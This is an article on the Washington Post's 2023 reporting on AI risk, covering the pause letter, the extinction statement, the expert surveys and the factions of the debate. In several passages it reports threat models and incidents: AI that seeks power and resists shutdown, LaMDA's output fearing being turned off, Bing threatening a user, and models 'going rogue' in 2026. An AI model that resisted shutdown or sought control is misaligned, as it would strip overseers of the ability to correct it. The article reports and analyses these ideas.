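# The Washington Post's coverage of AI risk in 2023: the pause letter, the extinction statement and effective altruist money

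## The Washington Post and the camps in the AI debate in early 2023

In 2023 the question of whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy humanity moved from a small circle of researchers, philosophers and donors to front pages and Senate hearings. At The Washington Post, Nitasha Tiku and Gerrit De Vynck reported on the technology industry, while Cat Zakrzewski and Cristiano Lima reported on the politicians who wanted to regulate it. Tiku had joined the paper in 2019 to write about the people who shape Silicon Valley's culture and those who live with the results, according to *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs* (Roush, 2026), which covered her layoff in February 2026. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had owned the Post since 2013, so its reporters were covering an industry in which their owner had a great deal of money.

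Two products from OpenAI, a San Francisco company, made the debate about AI urgent. The first, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022. It is a chatbot that responds to typed questions and instructions with fluent text. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word. Google and Meta had built similar models but had been cautious about letting the public use them. Anyone could use ChatGPT, and more than a million people tried it in its first five days. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that could interpret pictures as well as text.

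### The Post's stories before April 2023

Tiku had written about the appeal of such systems five months before ChatGPT's release, in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022). She interviewed Blake Lemoine, whose job at Google included testing an unreleased chatbot system, LaMDA, for hate speech. Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, with feelings and experiences of its own. His evidence included a transcript in which LaMDA's output described a deep fear of being turned off. Two Google executives examined his claims and rejected them. The company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and later fired him.

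When Tiku tried LaMDA herself, it first produced a denial that it was a person. Lemoine told her that she had not treated it like one, and once she phrased her questions as he advised, the dialogue became fluent. One would expect this of a program that continues whatever conversation it is given, so the transcripts are poor evidence of a mind. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tiku that "we haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind" behind machine-generated words. The industry was less united than Google's denial suggested. Fortune (2022) quoted Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, who called Lemoine's belief "a wake-up call" about how readily people confuse intelligence with consciousness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted in February 2022 that large language models "may be slightly conscious".

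After ChatGPT's release, the Post turned its attention to a race between companies. In January 2023 Tiku, De Vynck and a colleague published *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted. Six current and former Google and Meta employees told them about growing pressure to release products faster, possibly at the expense of safety reviews. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had publicly complained that an earlier Meta chatbot bored people "because it was made safe".

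In February, *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023) described the behavior of the chatbot Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing. It had generated text calling a German student a threat to its "security and privacy" and professing love to a newspaper columnist. In the story, which The Day reprinted under another title, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the speed of the release irresponsible. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had said at a conference that week that developers discover some of a model's abilities only after a million people have used it, and that one of those abilities might be skill at cyberattacks.

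In March, the Post published *GPT-4 has arrived. It will blow ChatGPT out of the water* (Harwell and Tiku, 2023; reposted by the website Basic Income Today). OpenAI was holding back GPT-4's image feature, partly because people might use it to identify strangers in photographs. The company also declined to describe its training data or methods, citing competition and safety, and researchers complained that it had not shared evaluations of bias. On 30 March (the date given in *Tech Firms are Laying Off Their AI Ethicists (Sigh)*, Nelson, 2023), the Post reported that several companies had cut the staff who study such problems. Elon Musk had laid off all but one of an 18-person team at Twitter, Microsoft had cut fewer than ten people, and Amazon's streaming service Twitch had dismissed the handful of people on its responsible AI team. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the Twitter team, said in the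 story (copied by the website Prasashan) that companies see AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center".

In these four stories, the danger is mostly companies rushing out flawed products. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2020, comments in three of them. Extinction barely comes up, except when Chowdhury mentions it as a distraction. The word "safety" also had a different meaning from the one it soon acquired. In the January story, Google's "AI safety process" is a review that kept products off the market for fear of bad publicity, for instance over bias.

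### The guide's four camps

The pause letter of late March, which asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, drew attention to other people and other fears. In April the Post published a guide to them, "Doomsday to utopia: Meet AI's rival factions". The copy on the trade site ITPro Today, *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), carries no byline. The guide covers a "small group of strange but influential subcultures" in Silicon Valley, with the stated aim of decoding their ideologies and financial incentives. Each of its four entries describes an argument, the people behind it and an estimate of their influence.

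The first camp is AI safety, a phrase that once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. It now also refers to research on making AI systems do what their makers intend and on preventing catastrophes, a field often called AI alignment. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), some writers count alignment as a third camp beside ethics and safety, while others count it as part of one of them. The safety camp worries most about a system that seeks power and harms people to avoid being turned off. Such a system would not need malice, because being shut down would make almost any goal harder to reach.

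The guide links this camp to three ideas that recur throughout the debate. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. It began with causes such as global poverty and came to give AI risk high priority. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, define longtermism more modestly, as giving a person in the far future the same moral weight as a person alive today. To conclude from equal weight that the far future is a priority, one must also assume that the future could hold vastly more people than the present, and that people now can affect whether they ever live.

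The guide takes its numbers from a thought experiment in *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which safe superhuman AI lets humanity settle the stars and produce trillions of future people. If a trillion lives are at stake, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation, more than most charities could hope to save. Critics of longtermism object to this kind of arithmetic, but the worry about AI need not depend on it. Anyone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everybody now alive has reason enough to act.

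The guide's author credits people in AI safety with "some useful ways of making AI safer for users" at OpenAI, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic. The camp also has influence through its donors, especially the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and through a close network of organisations whose research others cite, including an often-quoted survey of AI researchers.

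The AGI believers are "extremely excited" about artificial general intelligence, or AI as smart and capable as a human. According to the guide, they care about safety but hope that models like GPT-4 are steps toward AGI. OpenAI and DeepMind had both written AGI into their missions, and wealthy investors such as Musk and Peter Thiel sustained interest in the idea while most of the field ignored it. The guide rates this camp's influence very high. The chief executives of Microsoft and Google were now answering interviewers' questions about AGI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable.

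"Doomer" is a label, often hostile, for people who think advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The guide puts it more strongly, saying they have concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI, once plugged in, "will wipe out human life". Their leading voice is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wanted AI development shut down worldwide. According to the guide, his admirers find his theories prescient, while critics think they don't apply to modern machine learning. To show his reach, the guide cites two better-known people. His views influenced Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, and Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for accelerating AGI, the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted.

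AI ethicists concentrate on harm that AI already does, such as output biased by race and gender, fake media, and chatbots that pass for human. Many of them think talk of apocalypse exaggerates what the technology can do and so helps companies sell it. They add that a fixation on the machine's powers hides the decisions of the people who build it and lets companies escape blame for bad medical advice or leaks of private data. The best-known of these ethicists are Gebru and her co-authors on an early paper about the harms of large language models. According to the guide, technology companies were laying off their ethics teams, but policymakers were listening to the ethicists, and Gebru had spoken before the European Parliament.

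### Where the classification holds

The four labels describe different kinds of things, so one person can carry several, as some do in the guide. AI safety is a field of research, belief in AGI and belief in doom are hopeful and pessimistic forecasts, and ethics is a set of priorities. Musk was a major early donor to the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and he also brought the idea of AGI to OpenAI's other founders. Altman, a prime example of an AGI believer, said the worst case was "lights-out for all of us", as quoted in *The A.I. meteor is coming, and we are not prepared* (Shontell, 2023). The guide acknowledges that the groups "can be fairly fluid".

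Much of the overlap comes from shared origins. Justen, who works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, later surveyed the camps in *A guide to the AI tribes*. He traces safety researchers, doomers and AGI believers back to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list whose members included Yudkowsky, Bostrom and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. At the time, Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible. He had grown worried by 2010, when he introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks.

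The AI safety and doomer camps are the hardest to tell apart. Both fear that AI will cause human extinction, and Justen puts both under AI safety. They disagree about how likely extinction is and whether anyone can prevent it while development continues, so they give opposite advice. They disagree about Anthropic, for example, whose founders left OpenAI, reportedly over safety, and then built powerful models of their own. People close to Yudkowsky consider it a hypocrite that is speeding up a lethal technology. People close to Open Philanthropy tend to see it as a careful company that can do safety research on the strongest models and push its rivals towards better standards. Readers who take the guide's "doomer" to mean anyone worried about extinction will miss this disagreement. Yudkowsky has not softened his view, and in 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate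 Soares.

The split between ethicists and safety researchers is better supported. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 percent of collaborations were within one field. But their method of sorting papers by keywords is crude, and 51 percent of researchers with at least two papers in the set had used the vocabulary of both fields.

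Bristow and colleagues trace the division between the groups first to a factual disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. The alignment side expects uncontrollable systems to become possible eventually, while the ethics side puts the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found a similar split between people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The "tool" group knew less of the alignment literature, though the survey does not show whether unfamiliarity makes people sceptical or sceptics do not read it. Evidence might eventually settle this dispute, but not the second one that Bristow and colleagues describe, over whether to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, or to attend first to those who already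 bear the heaviest burdens. Even so, they find that both sides distrust the companies and support many of the same rules.

Several important people fit none of the four camps. In *The debate over whether AI will destroy us is dividing Silicon Valley*, De Vynck's Post story of May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said he came to fear smarter-than-human machines only after working with recent models. He had thought such machines were 30 to 100 years away, and now thought they were five to 20 years away. Sara Hooker, who directed the research lab of the AI start-up Cohere, said in the same story that far more working researchers were concerned with current risks than with existential ones. She gave no figures, but engineers inside the big companies told De Vynck much the same. Hooker and these engineers build AI, and are neither professional ethicists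 nor people predicting AGI.

LeCun, who is enthusiastic about AI but rejects the extinction scenario, is also hard to place. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares his position with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI. It attributes their dispute to different views on how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures as they have from those of earlier technologies. The guide also has no entry for effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that formed on Twitter in late 2022 and sees most regulation of AI as the real danger.

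Other writers divided the debate differently. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), published on the last day of March, sorts worries instead of people, into killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. This scheme can include trade unionists and generals, whom the Post's leaves out, but it omits the money and friendships that the Post wanted to expose. By September, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) had reduced the number of camps to three. Support for the pause letter did not match any of these groupings. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, did not sign it, and told De Vynck that people had "a variety of different motivations" for suggesting a pause.

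## The pause letter of March 2023

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) prompted much of this coverage. It is dated 22 March and reached the newspapers a week later. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that studies existential risks, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and it said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

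The signers argued that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" while labs raced to build stronger ones that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over even fulfilling jobs, and perhaps one day outsmart and replace humanity. They also cited OpenAI's recent statement that labs might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might have to agree to limit the growth of computing power, and said that point had come.

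The signers wanted labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. To show that society can stop a dangerous technology, a footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous to study them) and eugenics. Rival companies were not already selling any of these to millions of people.

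The letter asked labs to pause only the training of AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. The threshold was vague. The FAQ used "larger" instead of "more powerful", but OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT-4 was. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful. A lab in the middle of training a model could not have been sure whether the pause applied to it, and an inspector would have had the same trouble.

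### The Post's first report

The Post headlined its first report "Elon Musk and a handful of AI leaders ask for 'pause' on the tech". More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March (Kahn 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Musk was the most famous, but Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computer science's highest award, and Stuart Russell knew far more about AI. The total had reached 27,000 by mid-May and is now 31,810. Some early signatures were forged, including those of Yann LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began verifying each new signer.

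The text that Prasashan copied describes the signers as "a group of business leaders and academics" and gives more attention to those who had not signed. No senior executive from OpenAI or the Big Tech companies had signed, a serious weakness because they were the people who would have had to stop. Timnit Gebru had not signed either, though the first work in the letter's first footnote is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of large language models that she wrote with Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major.

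The report describes the proposal as a moratorium on "AI development", which is too broad, because the signers had written that they did not mean AI development in general. The rest of its summary of the demands is accurate.

The report's description of the sponsor is more debatable. It places the Future of Life Institute in "the longtermism movement", which it calls popular with tech billionaires. The institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* denies any affiliation with longtermism or effective altruism. But the effective altruist group Founders Pledge has given the institute money, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, and the letter's reading list includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Still, the letter does not appeal to trillions of future people, and a reader could sign it while rejecting longtermism.

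The report names three of the institute's donors: Musk, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency ethereum. According to the April guide that ITPro Today reprinted, the institute's biggest donation came from Musk. This appears to be wrong by a wide margin. InfluenceWatch puts Buterin's 2021 gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency, and the Future of Life Institute's *Funding* page credits him with its endowment. The Musk Foundation gave about $4.2 million that year, which made it the largest *listed* donor, as PC Gamer noted. This may explain the mistake, which made the letter look more like Musk's own project than it was.

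The March report also described chatbots as working "by simply guessing the right words to say next", based on trillions of words of training text. By August 2026 researchers had used AI to develop new viruses, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, so readers can learn little about what the technology can do from a description of how chatbots produce text.

### The argument and the signers

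De Vynck returned to the letter in mid-May, the week Sam Altman testified before the Senate. His story on the divisions in Silicon Valley relied mainly on two people for the case for concern. Geoffrey Hinton now expected smarter-than-human AI in five to 20 years. He had asked recent models questions that he thought required real understanding, and they had handled them. He compared the situation to the arrival of aliens whom people fail to take seriously "because they speak good English". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had helped lead the drafting of the letter. He described companies racing one another with little oversight. He predicted that systems able to reason better than people would try to take control of themselves, and that restraining them would then become steadily more complicated.

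Hinton's evidence is about how fast the technology was improving, and Aguirre's is about how competition affects companies. Neither establishes that a very capable system would seek control. That claim depends on the safety researchers' argument that being shut down would get in the way of almost any goal, which the story does not go into.

On the other side, Sara Hooker of Cohere argued that technological risk usually shifts gradually and "compounds from limitations that are currently present". If she is right, fixing today's faults is also the best preparation for later ones, and a sudden takeover is unlikely. The engineers who spoke to De Vynck anonymously claimed only that nobody needs to worry about a takeover "right now". Hinton could have agreed with them, since his shortest estimate was five years.

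The four Stochastic Parrots authors answered the letter on 31 March. Their paper had argued that a language model strings words together by probability, without regard to meaning, and that its fluency encourages people to see a mind in it. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes the harm to the actions of the people and companies that deploy these systems. The four asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

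Part of this reply directly counters the letter's argument, because language models are not about to outsmart anyone if they only imitate understanding. The letter was vulnerable here in 2023 because its two references for "human-competitive" systems were OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into its partnership with OpenAI. De Vynck pointed out that Microsoft stood to gain if people thought the technology was more advanced than it was. Rapid advances since then have favoured the letter on this point.

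The dispute was also about priorities. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The institute had not ignored those harms entirely. *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), published in its newsletter, listed bias, misinformation, autonomous weapons and damage to labour markets among the reasons for a pause, and criticised labs for cutting ethics staff. But none of the letter's central demands would have changed how companies used the models they already had, which is what the four authors cared about most.

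The rest of the reply is about who asked for the pause. The four authors called the institute "a longtermist organization" whose vision includes space colonies and "trillions of digital people", in a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced. That may explain why the institute wrote the letter, but it has no bearing on whether labs can control what they build. The description also doesn't fit all the signers. The psychologist Gary Marcus signed although he disagreed with those who expected self-improving machines soon, according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023).

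Musk attracted the most suspicion. De Vynck reported that he was building his own AI company and had recently invested in the expensive computers needed to train models. The April guide mentioned a theory that the six months were meant to help him catch up. GBH quoted a critic who called his signature "deeply hypocritical", given Tesla's resistance to accountability for its self-driving cars. Even if Musk was a hypocrite, that would not make the letter wrong, and it would not be evidence about Bengio's reasons. But the proposal would have let competitors catch up, because a ceiling at GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI and left everyone behind it free to keep training until they reached the same level.

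Altman, who had the most to lose from such a limit, said he agreed with parts of the letter but thought it lacked "technical nuance" and was the wrong way to regulate AI. OpenAI preferred to release its tools early, so that people could find and fix problems before the technology became more powerful. That argument doesn't fully answer the letter, because a pause would have left ChatGPT and GPT-4 in public use and given OpenAI six more months to learn from them before releasing a stronger model.

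The most damaging objection was that a pause could not work. In Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng saw no realistic way to stop every team unless governments intervened, which he thought would be terrible policy. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, was "not sure there is a single plug" to pull. Daniel Castro, of an industry-funded think tank, warned that China would gain an advantage. Hinton shared the worry about China, according to *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023), and thought a pause made no sense because the research would happen there instead.

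So the main person voicing concern in De Vynck's story opposed the letter's main demand. The Post's division of Silicon Valley into worried and unworried people leaves little room for the view that the danger is real but a pause would be useless. The signers had anticipated some of the difficulty by asking for government enforcement, but they had no way to bind a foreign rival, and an American moratorium would not have provided one.

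### The survey behind the 10 percent

The April guide also cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 10 percent that human inability to control AI "could end humanity". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) confirms the median, but its question was broader. Researchers gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expected humanity to survive under permanent machine rule could therefore have given a high figure.

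AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading conferences and received 738 responses (17 percent). Only 162 people answered the question behind the 10 percent figure, because the survey assigned questions at random to keep each questionnaire short. Another 149 estimated the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe for any reason, and their median was 5 percent. These results are inconsistent, since a catastrophe from loss of control cannot be likelier than one from any cause. AI Impacts suggested that the discrepancy might be due to chance or to people's common tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general category it belongs to.

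The number became less accurate as people repeated it. Tristan Harris, a technology critic whom the guide mentions, told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that humans would "go extinct" from their inability to control AI. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, wrote much the same in Time. Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* objected that 162 answers from 4,271 people was a response rate of 4 percent. That calculation is unfair because most people who took the survey never saw the question. The proper measure is the 17 percent response rate, which is still low enough that worried researchers could easily have replied more often than others.

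A larger survey followed in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported responses from 2,778 researchers, 15 percent of those contacted.

| Question on extinction or similar disempowerment | 2022 median (answers) | 2023 median (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) |
| From human inability to control AI | 10% (162) | 10% (661) |
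| From future AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 5% (655) |

The 10 percent median and the inconsistency both remained with four times as many answers, so chance probably doesn't explain the inconsistency. The safest summary is that the typical respondent put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.

Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding. The guide counted four funders with ties to effective altruism, and the group's own list supports this, naming Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Effective Altruism and the Future of Life Institute, among others. The FTX Future Fund encouraged the 2022 survey but went bankrupt before paying for it, and Open Philanthropy later gave $345,000 for the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the 2023 survey objected to these ties and said that merely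 asking about an existential threat promotes the idea of one.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered such complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The invitations did not mention risk, and much of the money went to paying respondents $50 each so that people other than enthusiasts would take part. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so committed worriers cannot have produced that result. Grace concedes that respondents may often have been thinking of something other than literal extinction.

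It is harder to judge how accurate the guesses are. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. The researchers' forecasts of AI progress were also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. When the 2023 question was about every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2116. The medians for extinction or disempowerment changed much less between surveys, but that does not show they are accurate.

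The survey result most relevant to the letter is seldom quoted. About 35 percent of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 27 percent chose the current speed and 38 percent chose faster progress. AI researchers as a group took the danger seriously in 2023, and 70 percent wanted society to give safety research more priority, but most did not want to slow down.

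### After the six months

No lab paused in 2023. Mollman reported that Musk told a conference in Paris in June, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," and said he had only wanted his view on record. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had guessed in March that the letter's backers probably meant it as a conversation starter. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

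The letter did better at starting a conversation. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law. The institute had an interest in claiming credit, and politicians would have taken up AI anyway because of ChatGPT.

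Its next major appeal, in September 2025, dropped the time limit. The statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed. They include five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

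Calls for a pause returned in August 2026, after Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents in which their models went rogue. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had written to Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg asking them to stop development. Like the signers of the 2023 letter, he quoted the companies' own words. He cited their earlier statements that they would stop or pause if their systems became too risky to control. Axios thought legislation was unlikely in the current Congress.

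This time some of the pressure came from inside the industry. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, which at least addresses the objection about China. OpenAI also slowed the release of its new model, Astra, but the model was already finished, whereas the 2023 letter had asked labs not to train such a system.

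## The extinction statement and the push for rules in Congress

### The statement and its signers

Two months after the pause letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a much shorter warning. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published it on 30 May 2023. In 22 words, the signers said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to entire societies. They did not say how AI might kill everyone, how likely that was or what governments should do about it.

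The Post covered the statement the same day in *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), which The Spokesman-Review reprinted. The reporters counted more than 350 signers, 38 of them from Google DeepMind. They pointed out that most of the field's influential leaders had not signed the pause letter but did sign this statement, including Altman, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and another senior Google executive, James Manyika. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, also signed. The chief executives of Google and Microsoft, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, were "notably absent", and no leader of Meta had signed either, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

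All five signers whom the Post named were company executives. The press release lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first, and also includes Stuart Russell, a former president of Estonia, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. By leaving out the academics, the Post made the statement look more like an industry document than it was, and later in the same story it asked whether the industry profits from such warnings. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the forgeries that had embarrassed the pause letter's sponsor.

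Dan Hendrycks, the computer scientist who runs the Center, told the Post that a single sentence would keep the main message from getting lost. He thought people had to acknowledge the stakes before they could have useful discussions about policy. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, he told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose (2023) that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and that the Center wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the risks and remedies.

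This worked because the pause letter's many demands had given people many reasons to refuse, but it also meant that Altman could sign the new statement without changing anything at OpenAI. The journalist Natasha Lomas, quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), pointed out that a pause would have put OpenAI's lead at risk, while the new statement only urged policymakers to focus on reducing risk.

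### Marketing and the nuclear comparison

Sceptics in the Post's story repeated the charge that such warnings help companies sell AI, and added that politicians who worry about distant dangers may neglect to regulate present ones. Other outlets gave the accusation more space. The Los Angeles Times, in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had written that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. The paper also recalled that Facebook had asked for regulation and then had a say when politicians wrote the laws. An essay in the magazine Undark predicted that action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic labs, and would cost far less than repairing the damage AI already does to jobs, equality and the environment.

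Hendrycks replied in the Post that people were underrating the threat and that nobody should conclude the technology was overhyped, but this only restated the disagreement. He gave Roose a better answer when he said that many people in the field already had these worries but voiced them only in private, so the statement was a "coming-out" for some of them. Worries kept from the public could not have served as advertising. The list of signatories doesn't fit the marketing theory well either. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak more freely, Bengio is a university professor, and Pichai and Nadella, who had a great deal of AI to sell, did not sign. Altman may still have been both worried and glad of the attention. The charge that talk of extinction distracts politicians is easier to check, because there is a record of what they did next.

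Tim Wu, a former White House technology adviser, objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He told the Post that AI was already doing clear harm that governments should address, but that nobody had "yet shown" it to be like nuclear technology. He gave that interview the week before the statement came out, when the comparison was already in circulation. Salon quoted a blunter critic, the retired nuclear scientist Cheryl Rofer, who called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people" and named global warming and nuclear weapons as the real risks.

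The signers had claimed that preventing extinction from AI deserves a priority similar to preventing nuclear war, not that AI resembles a bomb. But the Center blurred that distinction by heading its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and the Post's "on par with nukes" is a fair summary of that heading. Hendrycks compared the situation to the years before the atomic bomb, when scientists were discussing what might be coming. He added that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. If he is right, waiting until someone has "shown" the danger means waiting too long. The atomic analogy is weak in one respect, because by 1939 physicists had observed nuclear fission and could calculate the energy it released, while in 2023 nobody could make a comparable calculation about an AI takeover.

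Hendrycks also wrote that the world must deal with the harm AI is already doing. Wu's complaint about distraction therefore applies to how politicians might react, not to anything the Center asked for.

### "Grows sentient"

The Post's story misstates what the signers feared. It describes a growing faction warning of a scenario in which the technology "grows sentient and attempts to destroy humans in some way". Most safety researchers do not think the danger depends on sentience. They argue that a capable system would resist being shut down whatever its goal, whether or not it feels anything. Such a system could also destroy people without aiming to, simply because they were in the way.

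Neither the statement nor the press release mentions sentience. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Center divided the risks of AI into eight categories. Some of them, such as AI-designed chemical weapons and personalised disinformation, involve people misusing systems that follow their instructions. The category closest to the Post's scenario is the development of AI beyond the point where humans can control it, which depends on the AI's abilities rather than on whether it is sentient.

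The mistake makes the warning too easy to dismiss. Readers who remembered Tiku's story about Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who believed a chatbot was a person, had good reason to doubt that a language model would soon become sentient, and could easily have concluded that the danger was equally fanciful. The Post had done better in April, when its guide to the factions described a system that harms people to avoid being turned off.

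Roose avoided the mistake. He wrote that some people expected AI to become powerful enough to cause "societal-scale disruptions within a few years", and added that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". This is fair, since the signers had not explained it. Times readers also learned more than Post readers about who was worried, because Roose named Hinton, Bengio and Dario Amodei among the signers and noted that Yann LeCun was not one of them. But they learned less about why one might distrust the signers. Roose did not report the suspicion about commercial motives, and remarked only that executives were in the "unusual position" of warning about something they were racing to build.

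### Altman before the Senate

Lawmakers and the White House generally did not acknowledge the pause letter in the first days after its release, TechTarget reported in *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*. They were much more interested in Altman, who testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement.

Sam Altman told senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus reported in *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause 'harm to the world'* (reprinted in The Spokesman-Review). He gave fairly near-term examples, including emotional manipulation, drone strikes and "one-on-one interactive disinformation", in which a chatbot tries to sway each voter individually. Matt O'Brien reported that Altman mostly avoided specifics when senators pressed him for his worst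 fear.

Altman proposed a new government agency to set standards for AI, tests of whether models could "go rogue and start acting on their own", and audits by independent experts. The agency could be American or global, according to Cheddar, and would license the most powerful systems and withdraw licences from companies that broke the rules. He was less forthcoming about measures that would have affected OpenAI's existing business, sidestepping a requirement to disclose training data and a request to promise not to train models on artists' copyrighted work. He also defended OpenAI's policy of releasing products early. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's top Republican, warned that companies might capture an agency meant to regulate them.

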